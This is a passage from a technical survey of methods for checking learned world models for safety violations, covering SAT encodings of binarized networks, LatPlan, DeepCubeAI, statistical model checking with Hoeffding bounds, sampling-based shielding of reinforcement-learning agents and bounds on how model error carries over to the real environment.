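Splitting a step helps in the symbolic encoding, because each small step changes only one token and no diagram has to hold products of probabilities. It doesn't make an explicit table smaller. With two tokens, a single unsplit row would have $512^2 = 262{,}144$ successors, while the split version has 512 transitions to intermediate states and 512 from each of these, for a total of 262,656.

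Splitting a transition into small steps avoids multiplying its factors together, but each factor can still have too many parents. In IRIS, the transformer predicts each token from a window of up to 320 tokens, or 2,880 bits. The diagram for a single step could still be as large as a table with a row for every setting of those bits.

### Searching for a violation with a SAT solver

A less ambitious approach is to ask whether the learned model can reach a crash within $k$ steps at all. This is bounded model checking. Let $I$ be a formula for the initial state and $T$ a formula that is true when action $a_t$ leads from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The question is whether some choice of states and actions satisfies

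$$I(s_0) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{k-1} T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{t=0}^{k} \mathrm{crash}(s_t) .$$

A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula. If it finds them, the values describe a run that ends in a crash. If it proves that no such values exist, the learned model cannot crash within $k$ steps. An SMT solver also accepts arithmetic, for example on the 8-bit weights of a quantized network, but each multiplication adds many logical conditions.

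Binarized networks avoid the multiplications. Their weights and activations are all +1 or −1, so a neuron only has to count how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights. Take a neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 that switches on when at least two inputs match. Its output $v$ satisfies

$$v \;\leftrightarrow\; \big(x_1 + x_2 + (1 - x_3) \ge 2\big),$$

where each $x_i$ is 1 for an active input and 0 otherwise. Six short clauses express this, such as "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, then $v$ is true". But a neuron with 128 inputs and a threshold of 64 would need more than $10^{37}$ clauses of this kind, one for each set of 64 inputs.

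*Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (Say and Sanner, 2018) uses a counting circuit instead. The circuit sorts and merges the inputs in small groups and adds helper variables that record whether at least one, two, three or more inputs match. For $n$ inputs and a threshold $p$, the number of clauses grows as $n \log^2 p$, compared with about $np$ for an earlier encoding. The new encoding also lets the solver deduce forced values without guessing. For instance, once $p$ inputs match, the solver can deduce that the neuron is on. The new encoding was faster than the old one on every test problem.

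Say and Sanner trained binarized networks on 200,000 transitions from each environment and kept the smallest network with a test error below 3%. Their planner copies the network once per time step and searches for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal with the lowest total penalty. They compared a SAT-based solver with one for binary linear programs, which express the same conditions as inequalities. They ran the tests on a laptop with a one-hour limit per problem.

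| Environment | Largest network (inputs : hidden layers : outputs) | Steps | Average time, SAT-based | Average time, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a maze | 29 : 128 : 128 : 25 | 4–10 | 529 s | 1,283 s |
| Inventory control | 8 : 128 : 128 : 5 | 5–8 | 55 s | 0.5 s |
| Computer maintenance | 20 : 128 : 128 : 128 : 15 | 2–4 | 1,627 s | 3,006 s |
| Cellda | 12 : 128 : 128 : 4 | 8–12 | 344 s | 285 s |

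The SAT-based solver found plans for all 27 problems and proved 25 optimal, while the linear solver found plans for 20 and proved 19 optimal. The linear solver was faster on easy problems but slower on those that took more than about 100 seconds. *Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Networks Benchmarks for MaxSAT Evaluation 2021* (2021) later turned problems of this kind into a test set for a solver competition.

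Cellda comes closest to a safety question. In this game, the agent must fetch a key and leave through a door without being hit by an enemy, and the network must learn from data how the enemy moves. In one example, the successful plan begins by waiting two steps so that the enemy gets stuck behind a block. To search for a violation instead, one would replace the goal "reach the door" with "get hit". This search should often be easier, because any violation will do, not just an optimal one. Proving that no violation exists, however, requires the solver to rule out every possible run.

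These networks are small enough for an explicit table, though. The largest has 29 input bits, so it has at most $2^{29}$ (about 540 million) combinations of state and action. Each has one successor, so the whole table would take about two gigabytes. A solver is worth using only when there are too many combinations to enumerate, and the experiments don't include such a case. A binarized version of DWMR's predictor for the 8-puzzle would be a harder test, because its hidden layer also has 128 units but its state has 64 bits.

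Say and Sanner also checked the plans against a simulator. If a plan failed there, they added a clause forbidding that exact sequence of actions and ran the solver again. The SAT-based solver found a working plan for 23 of the 27 problems, and at most five problems needed extra clauses. The same loop would remove false alarms from a safety check, since the simulator can replay every reported crash. It would not find real crashes that cannot occur in the learned model.

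A SAT solver also ignores how likely a transition is. A softmax predictor gives every code a nonzero probability of following any other, so the solver would always find that a crash is possible. One can keep only the most probable next code, which makes the model deterministic, as Say and Sanner's already is. If the network's probabilities take only a few values, one can instead give each transition a weight of $-\log p$ and search for the crashing run with the lowest total weight, which is the most probable one. Its probability is a lower bound on the maximum crash probability, but may be far below it. If 100 crashing runs with the same actions each have a probability of 0.001, the solver returns 0.001, although their total probability is 0.1.

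### LatPlan: training a network to fit a planner

One can also restrict the network so that what it learns fits into a symbolic language, rather than encoding whatever it has learned. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) does this with a system called LatPlan, which trains only on pairs of images showing a scene before and after an unknown action. LatPlan learns a list of actions and a bit vector for each image, and exports both to PDDL, the standard input language of planning software. Given images of the start and the goal, the existing planner Fast Downward then finds a sequence of actions, which LatPlan's decoder shows as a series of pictures.

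The target is a simple kind of model known as STRIPS. A state is the set of bits that are true. Each action has preconditions, which say what certain bits must be before it can happen, and two lists of effects: the bits it switches on (ADD) and the bits it switches off (DEL). The next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{DEL}(a)) \cup \mathrm{ADD}(a) .$$

The effects depend only on the action, so an action that flips a switch has to be split into two, one for when the switch is off and one for when it is on.

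**Stable bits.** LatPlan's autoencoder represents an image with up to 300 bits and is trained with the two-class version of Gumbel-softmax. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the random draw, but a bit whose probability is close to 0.5 can still flip when the image changes slightly. One situation then has several codes, some of which may be disconnected from the rest. A safety check can therefore miss a path to a crash, even if the planner searches the whole state space, because the path may lead to one code of a situation and continue from another.

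To make bits more stable, Asai and colleagues train them towards a 0.1 probability of being 1, instead of the usual 0.5, so a bit stays 0 unless information in the image switches it on. With this change, the planner much less often ran out of states to search without finding a plan. DWMR's variance term instead favours bits that are on half the time.

An early version of LatPlan predicted the next bits with an unrestricted network. When Asai used a random forest to translate such a network into PDDL, the file was too large for modern planners to process. This is direct evidence that an ordinary transition network may have no compact symbolic form, even for a simple puzzle.

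The later versions calculate each new bit $z'_j$ from only the old value of the same bit and the action:

$$z'_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_j(z_j) + e_{a,j} \ge 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $m_j$ is an increasing function and $e_{a,j}$ is a learned number for the action's effect on the bit. Suppose $m_j(0) = -1$ and $m_j(1) = 1$. If the effect is 3, the sum is positive for both old values, so the action always switches the bit on. If it is −3, the action always switches the bit off, and if it is 0.5, the bit keeps its value. No action can turn both 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, because that would require $m_j(0) > m_j(1)$ and $m_j$ is increasing. Asai and colleagues prove that in a perfectly trained network every action therefore either switches a given bit on, switches it off or leaves it alone.

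This makes the export easy. An action's ADD list is the bits that come out as 1 when the action is applied to a vector of zeros, and its DEL list is the bits that come out as 0 when it is applied to a vector of ones. To learn the preconditions, LatPlan trains a second copy of the mechanism to predict the old bits from the new ones.

In the factored transitions, each bit's only parent is itself, so a BDD for one action needs at most three tests per bit. For the 8-puzzle, LatPlan used 225 bits and 1,665 actions. The BDDs for all actions together therefore need at most $225 \times 3 \times 1{,}665 \approx 1.1$ million tests, for a code with $2^{225}$ nominal values.

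This increases the number of actions. LightsOut is a 5 × 5 grid of lights in which pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. It has 25 moves, but STRIPS needs a separate action for every on-off pattern of the affected lights, for a total of 512. LatPlan learned 941 actions. In practice, $m_j$ is also not guaranteed to be increasing, so an action occasionally flips a bit. The export then splits the action in two for each such bit. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this turned 1,115 actions into more than 47,000.

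### How often the plans were valid

Asai and colleagues tested LatPlan on image versions of six puzzles, with 5,000 or 20,000 training transitions. They mostly generated 40 problems per puzzle, with the start and goal 7 or 14 steps apart. A separate program for each puzzle checked whether the decoded images showed a legal solution. The last column shows how many of the valid plans were also as short as possible. They didn't determine this for Blocksworld.

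| Puzzle | Plans found | Valid | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle with handwritten digits | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 15-puzzle cut from a photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with distorted images | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Blocksworld, rendered in 3D | 34 | 33 | – |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |

The learned preconditions made a large difference. A version that instead inferred preconditions from bits that never varied in the training data found only one valid plan in Blocksworld and 14 in Sokoban.

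LatPlan did poorly on one puzzle that looks much easier, the Towers of Hanoi with four disks and four towers, which has only 256 valid states. Asai and colleagues suspect this is partly because some features are rare. The smallest disk seldom appears near the top of the picture, so the encoder gets few chances to learn it. Dangerous situations are often similarly rare. The other puzzles also had favourable training data, sampled at random from the whole state space. A robot exploring the real world can't easily collect such data.

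### Implausible states and how to avoid them

Every plan in the table is correct in the exported PDDL model, but the invalid ones pass through codes or transitions that don't exist in the puzzle. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (Takata and Fukunaga, 2023) shows an 8-puzzle example in which one of the pictures has two zeros and a digit that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6. A board in the real 8-puzzle has at most four successors, but in the paper's learned version, the largest number of successors met during a search averaged about 125.

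The success rates also depend heavily on the training settings. For each puzzle, Asai and colleagues reported the setting that produced the most valid plans. Takata and Fukunaga trained the 8-puzzle model with 60 settings and tested each on 20 planning problems. Only three settings led to an optimal plan for every problem, and many led to no valid plans. Picking a good setting requires a program that recognises valid plans, which is not available for an unfamiliar environment.

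Takata and Fukunaga therefore changed the search. Their planner decodes every state it evaluates and compares the picture with the goal image. Sliding a tile moves pixels around but doesn't create or destroy them, so the share of dark and bright pixels should stay the same. The program sorts the pixels of each picture into ten brightness levels and computes

$$h(s) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{\big(H_r[b] - H_s[b]\big)^2}{H_r[b]},$$

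where $H_s[b]$ is the number of pixels at level $b$ in the decoded state and $H_r[b]$ the number in the goal image. A second version measures the difference with the KL divergence. The search prefers states with a low $h$, whereas an ordinary planner prefers states that seem close to the goal.

They tested this on models with mediocre settings. The table shows how many valid plans A* found across 20 problems. A* is a standard search algorithm that also takes plan length into account.

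| Puzzle | A* without guidance | A* with brightness formula | A* with KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 1 | 15 | 19 |
| 15-puzzle | 15 | not tested | 20 |

A search that ignored plan length solved all 20 Hanoi problems with either measure, but its plans were longer. Decoding slowed the search to fewer than 100 states per second on the 15-puzzle, where each problem took 8.3 hours on average.

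The measure suits puzzles in which objects only move. It would fail in LightsOut, where every move changes the amount of light in the picture. It is also computed from one state at a time, so it can't detect an impossible jump between two valid boards.

A planner needs only one good path, so steering it away from implausible states is enough. A model checker that computes a maximum crash probability covers every path, so it would have to exclude those states, for example by sending their probability to a sink. That requires a plausibility threshold, which might also exclude real crashes, because broken glass or smoke would change the brightness of a picture just as a hallucinated digit does.

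### Probabilities and hidden information

LatPlan assumes that each image shows the full state and that every action has one outcome. Asai and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations to remove in future work.

Random outcomes would do more harm than a few wrong bits. LatPlan creates its own action labels by comparing the images before and after each transition. Suppose that "go" from near the edge leads to a crash half the time and to the goal the other half. LatPlan would have to give these outcomes different labels because their effects differ. The planner could then pick the label that leads to the goal, as if the robot could choose the outcome, and report a safe plan despite the 0.5 probability of a crash. Using the robot's actual commands as labels would prevent this, but a single STRIPS action could not describe both outcomes.

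LatPlan's planner is similarly limited to searching for a path to one completely specified state. A label like "crash" usually covers many states, so a safety check would need a goal that fixes only some of the bits. PDDL allows such goals, but LatPlan does not yet support them.

### Training for a compact encoding

Two constraints on training would help most. The first is that each action changes few bits. DWMR's locality term encourages this, and each unchanged bit then needs only three tests. But DWMR's predictor still reads all 64 bits to determine which ones change, so the diagrams for the changing bits can be as large as before. The second constraint is that each factor has few parents, which directly limits the size of every table. LatPlan allows only one parent per bit and makes up for it with more actions.

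For a probabilistic model, training should also restrict the network to a short list of probabilities, for example 16 fixed values. Nearly equal probabilities would then be exactly equal, with no later rounding error to account for. With 64 bits, three parents per bit and four actions, the transitions would fit into $64 \times 2^3 \times 4 = 2{,}048$ probabilities. Some of the parents could be bits already sampled for the same time step, to avoid impossible combinations such as a robot on both sides of a pillar. It is an open question how much accuracy this would lose and whether the crash probabilities themselves would have a compact diagram.

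Published systems have parts of this design. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (DWMR) leaves random environments to future work, so its model has local changes but no probabilities. Asai and colleagues' survey lists four systems that learn from noisy observations and export PPDDL, the probabilistic version of PDDL. The most recent, DeepSym (2020), applies the same kind of binary encoder as LatPlan to robot data. PPDDL rules are much closer to a PRISM program than the weights of a Dreamer model are. However, these systems learn in separate stages, require action labels and assume the observations show the full state. They show that probabilistic rules can be learned, but not that a world model with memory could be trained to produce them.

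## Searching and sampling when exhaustive checking is impossible

When a code has too many values to list and its transitions have no compact diagram, a program can still explore part of the world model. It can search for a path that ends in a crash, or run many random rollouts and count the crashes. Discrete codes make search more efficient because a program can compare two of them exactly, but sampling works just as well without them.

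### Recognising a repeated state

In IceSlider, the sliding game on an 8 × 8 board, an agent that can move in four directions has $4^{20}$ sequences of 20 moves, about a trillion. But a level has at most 64 positions, so nearly all of these sequences revisit positions. Graph search stores every state it reaches and ignores any new path to a stored state unless that path is shorter. With discrete codes, checking whether a state is stored takes only a table lookup. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) contrasts graph search with beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising states at each step and no record of earlier ones.

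A continuous latent rarely takes exactly the same value twice, so the program needs a rule for when two vectors represent the same state. *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (Bagatella, Rolínek and colleagues, 2021) builds such a rule into training. Its planner, PPGS, represents each image as a point on a sphere in 16 dimensions, and one loss term pushes successive states at least 0.1 apart. During the search, PPGS treats two points less than 0.05 apart as the same state.

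Bagatella and colleagues measured what this contributes by switching it off in a version of the planner that has to find the whole plan from the first image. The success rate fell from 43% to 27% in a maze game and from 76% to 31% in DigitJump, where the agent jumps as many cells as the handwritten digit under it indicates. The full planner also compares each new image with its prediction and replans if they don't match. It solved 97% of unseen IceSlider levels and 99% of unseen DigitJump levels.

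A rule that treats two latent points as the same state when they are close enough can give inconsistent results. Suppose the threshold is between 0.04 and 0.08, points A and B are 0.04 apart, B and C are also 0.04 apart, and A and C are 0.08 apart. Then A counts as the same state as B, and B as the same state as C, but A and C count as different. The points the search keeps therefore depend on which one it finds first. PPGS drops points until no two new ones are too close together. Discrete codes avoid the problem because they can be compared for exact equality, and if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

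### DeepCubeAI

*Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search* (Agostinelli and Soltani, 2024) presents DeepCubeAI, a planner that relies on comparing states exactly. Its encoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each bit and rounds it, using a straight-through gradient in training. A decoder reconstructs the image from the bits, and a transition network predicts the next bits from the current bits and the action. The model has no memory, so the bits are the full state.

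The loss has two parts. $L_r$ is the squared reconstruction error for the images before and after an action. $L_m$ makes the transition network and the encoder agree. Let $z'$ be the encoder's output for the next image, $\hat z'$ the predicted output, $r$ the rounding and sg the stop-gradient. Then, averaged over the training batch,

$$L_m = \tfrac12 \lVert r(z') - \mathrm{sg}[r(\hat z')] \rVert^2 + \tfrac12 \lVert \mathrm{sg}[r(z')] - \hat z' \rVert^2 .$$

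The first term moves the encoder's bits towards the predicted ones, and the second moves the prediction towards the encoder's bits. The total loss is $(1-\omega)L_r + \omega L_m$. A code that never changes would make $L_m$ zero, so training starts with $\omega = 0.0001$, which makes the loss almost entirely reconstruction, and raises $\omega$ to 0.5 over 120,000 iterations. Agostinelli and Soltani first trained the autoencoder and then the transition network, but the resulting model made mistakes. When they trained both together, the encoder could also learn bits that are easy to predict.

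In use, the program rounds every prediction before the next step, which removes any error below 0.5. If a bit should be 1 and the network outputs 0.93, the next step starts from 1, whereas a continuous model would start from 0.93 and might drift further.

Agostinelli and Soltani tested whether rounding prevents drift by running ten sequences of 10,000 random actions in each of four environments and comparing the decoded images with the true ones. They repeated the test with a continuous model that had the same architecture and training but no rounding. On the Rubik's cube, the continuous model drifted badly while the discrete one stayed correct. In Sokoban, IceSlider and DigitJump, neither model accumulated any error, so only the Rubik's cube result is evidence that rounding prevents drift. The other three games may be easier, since most steps change only the agent's position, and in Sokoban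 random moves soon push the boxes against walls, where they stay.

To solve a problem, DeepCubeAI encodes images of the start and the goal. A second network, trained on imagined sequences, estimates how many moves remain. Q* search, a faster variant of A*, uses these estimates to choose what to explore next. The "greedy" column below shows how often the agent reached the goal within 100 steps without searching, by always taking the move with the lowest estimate.

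| Environment | Problems | Greedy | With search | Shortest possible solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Rubik's cube, start and goal swapped | 1,000 | 0% | 99.9% | 21.9% |
| Sokoban | 1,000 | 41.9% | 100% | – |
| IceSlider | 100 | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DigitJump | 100 | 90% | 100% | 96% |

On the last two games, DeepCubeAI did slightly better than PPGS on the same levels. But PPGS has no network to guide its search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using discrete rather than continuous latents.

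The single failure, on the swapped cube, happened because the search did not recognise the goal's code. Agostinelli and Soltani suspect a prediction error above 0.5, which rounding turns into a wrong bit. The search compares codes exactly, so one wrong bit makes a different state. A cube's code has 400 bits, so even if each bit were right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole code would be right in about 96% of predictions.

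The real error rate must be far lower than that, but we can't conclude from the rollouts that it is zero. If all 100,000 predictions for the cube were right, and we treat them as independent, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 100,000. An average search on the cube generated 200,000 states, so up to about six of those could still come from wrong predictions. A few wrong transitions matter little when searching for a solution, but in a search for crashes, one wrong transition into a crash code is enough to produce a false alarm.

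### What a search can and can't show

To search for a safety violation, one replaces the goal with the label "crash". DeepCubeAI accepts only a single goal image, but many different codes can be crashes. DeepXube, Agostinelli's newer package, accepts any program that tests whether a state is a goal, so it could use a crash classifier. But its users still have to write the transition function themselves, and Agostinelli lists learned transition models as future work. The network that guides the search would also have to learn the distance to the nearest crash.

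A successful search returns a list of actions that leads to a crash in the world model. Someone can then decode the states along the path and replay the actions in a simulator.

A search that finds nothing proves something only if it follows every action from every state it reaches, discards nothing, and continues until no new states appear. This is easy in a level of IceSlider, which has at most 64 positions, but infeasible on the Rubik's cube, which has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$. Of those, 200,000 positions are about five in a million billion. Even the 1.3 billion codes that would fit in 64 gigabytes, at 50 bytes each, are a negligible share. DeepCubeAI can solve such a cube because it has to find only one path.

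A level-by-level search can give a partial result: if it expands every state up to depth $k$ without finding a crash, the model has no crash within $k$ steps. A guiding network that only changes the order of exploration doesn't prevent a complete search, but discarding states does. PPGS keeps at most 256 new states per level and drops the rest at random, so its failure to find a path is only weak evidence that none exists.

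Even a complete search over codes can miss a crash if the encoder merges two situations. Suppose the search first reaches a code from a harmless situation and later from a dangerous one. It ignores the second path because the code is already in its table. The same happens in Dreamer, because the code is only part of the state. Comparing the recurrent states as well would bring back the problem of choosing a distance.

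Both DeepCubeAI and PPGS assume that each action has exactly one outcome and that the image shows the full state. In a model with random outcomes, a complete search has to follow every outcome that has positive probability. A softmax predictor gives every code positive probability, so the search would have to follow all of them.

### Statistical model checking

Simulation avoids the state space altogether. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes statistical model checking as a combination of simulation and statistics that gives an estimate together with its likely error. For a world model, the procedure is short:

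1. Fix the policy, the starting state and a time limit, such as 100 steps.
2. Run $n$ independent rollouts and record for each one whether it crashes.
3. Report the share that crashed, $\hat p$, as the estimate of the crash probability $p$.

Each rollout is like a toss of a coin that shows "crash" with probability $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of crashes can stray from $p$:

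$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2 e^{-2 n \varepsilon^2} .$$

To be wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\delta$, it is enough to make the right-hand side at most $\delta$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2 \varepsilon^2} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $3.689 / 0.0002$, or about 18,450 rollouts. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so this many rollouts is enough for a model with four states or one with $10^{867}$. At DreamerV2's usual 15 steps each, the rollouts produce about 277,000 imagined states, less than a millionth of what the agent imagines during training.

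Ten times the precision, however, takes a hundred times as many rollouts, or about 1.8 million for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* points out that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every $p$. If the crash probability is near 0.05, the normal approximation gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with about 1,800 rollouts.

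Sampling rollouts doesn't require discrete latents. A rollout carries along whatever the model uses as its state, including a recurrent vector or a window of past frames, and never requires comparing two states. The method would work just as well for Dreamer 4, whose latents are continuous, or for a robot with continuous actions, as long as there is a way to label crashes. Unimix causes some of the sampled crashes, so one should leave out its uniform part here as well.

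The estimate holds only for the policy that produced the rollouts. For the robot at the ledge, rollouts of the policy that always backs away would show no crashes, and they would not help estimate the risk of the policy that gambles, which crashes with probability 0.05. The review describes a version called deep statistical model checking, in which a trained network picks the actions in a hand-written model, and this too checks only that network's policy.

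Testing several policies is feasible. To have 95% confidence in the estimates for 1,000 policies at once, each policy needs about 53,000 rollouts instead of 18,450. But a robot with 20 states and four actions in each has $4^{20}$ memoryless policies, about a trillion, and a trained world model has far more. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications* searches for the worst policy by learning a confidence interval for every state and action, and mostly samples the action whose upper limit is highest. The program has to recognise when it returns to a state, so exact codes are useful again here. It also has to visit each relevant state many times, which limits the method to small state sets.

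**Rare events.** If the crash probability is one in a million, 18,450 rollouts have about a 98% chance of containing no crash, which gives an estimate of 0. That estimate is correct to within 0.01, but it can't show whether the system meets a requirement of at most one in ten million. When none of $n$ rollouts crashes, the 95% upper limit on the crash probability is about $3/n$, so supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million crash-free rollouts. Estimating a probability that small to within 10% of its value would take almost 400 million. A checker with a complete transition table can calculate a probability of one in a million as easily as one in ten.

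Rare mistakes matter in learned policies too. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a policy for Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes in the ice, that agrees with an expert in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. This mistake hardly changes an average over test states, but simulated runs reveal it if they often pass through that state. In the paper's experiment, fewer than 100 runs gave a good estimate of the expected reward. For a probability, however, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimate only to within about 0.14 after 100 runs, so the result from one small game does not justify using so few runs in a safety check.

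### Sampling futures to veto actions

A program can also sample possible futures while the agent acts, and step in if too many of them end badly. This is a form of shielding, in which a monitor replaces an agent's unsafe actions. An earlier method for Atari used the real game as its simulator and, in the worst case, had to try every sequence of actions. With 18 actions, there are 1.9 million five-step sequences.

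Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample from a DreamerV3 world model instead. They add a network that predicts a cost, which is $C$ in a state that violates the safety rule and 0 otherwise. They also train two policies in the world model, a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that minimises cost. At every step of the real game:

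1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program samples 512 futures of 15 steps that begin with this action and continue with the task policy.
3. It adds up the predicted costs of each future, with later costs counting slightly less. Two further networks, called safety critics, estimate the costs after the 15 steps, which extends the view to 30.
4. A future counts as safe if its total is below what a single violation at step 30 would cost.
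5. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

Six unsafe futures out of 512 are enough for a veto. The aim is to keep the probability of a violation within the next 30 steps below 10%, and the strict threshold leaves a margin of 9 percentage points for errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling error alone stays within this margin in 99.95% of checks.

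Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on five Atari games with rules such as "never crash the car" in the racing game Enduro. In Seaquest, a submarine must not surface without a rescued diver, run out of oxygen or take a hit. They counted violations over 10 million training steps, with one run per game. The last column gives results for a DreamerV3 agent that receives an adjustable penalty for violations.

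| Game | DreamerV3 | With shielding | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |

Shielding reduced violations in every game, by 97% in KungFuMaster but only 21% in Enduro, where two agents without a world model or a shield had even fewer violations. It did not noticeably reduce reward, and the best score in Seaquest rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because staying alive also lets the agent score more. With one run per game, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even in the best case, over 10,000 violations remained, partly because the agent has to learn the world model, the costs and the backup policy from scratch.

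The method also has a theorem about the real environment. The theorem assumes that the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon/n$ in any state, where $n$ is the number of steps. This condition is too weak by a factor of two, because the proof wrongly bounds the resulting error in the violation probability by $n/2$ times the error per step. If the real system never crashes and the model adds a 1% chance of a crash at every step, the model's crash probability over ten steps is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$, which exceeds the proof's bound of 0.05.

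*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a stricter condition that does suffice, a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state. For $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and 30 steps, this limit is 0.0000045 nats. DreamerV3's free bits switch off the KL loss below 1 nat, so its training gives no reason to expect a divergence that small. The violation counts are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

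The 2024 experiments moved to Safety Gym, with five runs per task. Simulated robots there drive to a goal past hazards, and the fastest route often leads through one. The plain shield gave erratic results, apparently because the task policy kept steering towards the hazard while the shield kept braking. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore let the task policy learn from the costs as well. With the simplest version of this change, the agent committed 37% to 57% as many violations as the penalty agent on three tasks, but its returns were also lower, for example 10.6 against 15.8 on the hardest navigation task. This version became unstable in a longer run of 10 million frames, while two more elaborate versions did not.

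*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) has the shield check a proposed action by assuming that the backup policy takes over afterwards, whereas the older method assumes that the task policy stays in control. Suppose a robot is at "clear", its task policy always chooses "go", and the risk limit is 0.01. The older check would reject "go" because the task policy would later choose "go" near the edge and crash with probability 0.05. The new check allows it because the backup policy can still back away, and rejects "go" only when the robot proposes it near the edge.

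RECREG also handles rules that depend on the past, such as "surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". An automaton with 31 states tracks this rule, and in the tabular case the method pairs each MDP state with an automaton state. In small environments with known transitions, the shield uses exact model checking. If the transitions are unknown, it can estimate them from counts. In large environments, it samples from DreamerV3 instead. In Seaquest, over five runs and two safety rules, this version earned higher returns than the 2023 method with a low rate of violations.

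### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on the number of full states and on the question:

1. **List the states** if the model can reach at most a few hundred million from the start and each has few successors, or if the code is as small as in the Gumbel state space model. Only a complete table gives the worst policy and the probability of rare crashes without further assumptions.
2. **Use a symbolic encoding** if there are too many states, but each factor depends on few others and the probabilities take few different values. If the diagrams for a handful of factors are already huge, the complete model won't fit either.
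3. **Search** if the model is deterministic and one violation would be enough to reject the system. Close loops by exact comparison if the code is the full state. Don't count an unfinished search as evidence of safety beyond the depth it has covered completely.
4. **Sample** if the policy is fixed, the property has a time limit and the acceptable risk is not too small. A limit of 0.05 takes a few thousand rollouts. A limit of one in a billion takes three billion without a single crash.

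Search and sampling can also work together. If a search finds actions that lead to a crash, rollouts with those actions show how likely the crash is when outcomes are random. Dreamer's recurrent state rules out a table and exact comparison, so sampling is the only one of the four methods that works on an unmodified Dreamer model.

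## Judging what the verdict says about the real environment

A model checker's result, such as a maximum crash probability of 0.05 for a robot, applies only to the finite MDP given to the checker. The real robot may crash far more often if the learned probabilities are wrong, so a claim about the real environment also needs a bound on the model's error.

### How errors add up over a run

The usual measure of error for one row of the transition table is the total variation distance. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

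$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| .$$

If "go" from "near edge" really leads to a crash with probability 0.5 and the model says 0.45, the distance is 0.05.

Suppose that every row of the model is within $e$ of the true one. Start the model and the environment in the same state and run the same policy in both. Two distributions at distance $e$ have $1-e$ of their probability in common, so one can draw the two next states jointly in such a way that they differ with probability at most $e$. The two runs therefore stay together for $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$. A crash within $T$ steps can happen in one run and not in the other only if they have separated, which gives

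$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\text{crash}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{crash})\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^T \;\le\; T e .$$

The same holds for any other event that the first $T$ steps decide.

With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the simple bound $Te$ is 0.5 and the sharper one is 0.395. If the crash probability in the model is 0.02, the real one could then be as high as 0.41, which makes the result useless as a safety claim. Limiting the difference to 0.01 over 50 steps requires an $e$ of about 0.0002. The sharper bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because the difference equals the bound when one system has a 1% chance of crashing at every step and the other never crashes.

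Dreamer is far from achieving such an $e$. For a code with 32 factors of 32 classes, unimix alone changes the sampled code in about 27% of steps. If the true next code is nearly certain, $e$ is about 0.27 and the bound over ten steps is 0.96. Removing unimix from the table still leaves the error from training. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.71 at DreamerV3's free-bits threshold of 1 nat.

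The bound is so loose partly because it counts the full $e$ at every step. Errors matter only in states that runs reach, so one can replace $Te$ with the expected sum of the errors along a run. For example, the model with a crash probability of 0.45 at the edge instead of 0.5 is otherwise correct. A robot that always goes on reaches the edge with probability 0.1, so the expected error is $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. This equals the actual difference between the true crash probability from "clear", 0.05, and the model's, 0.045.

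It also helps to put $e$ into the table before checking. Let an adversary shift up to $e$ of the probability in each row towards a crash, while "goal" and "crash" remain end states. With $e = 0.01$, the robot's maximum crash probabilities become

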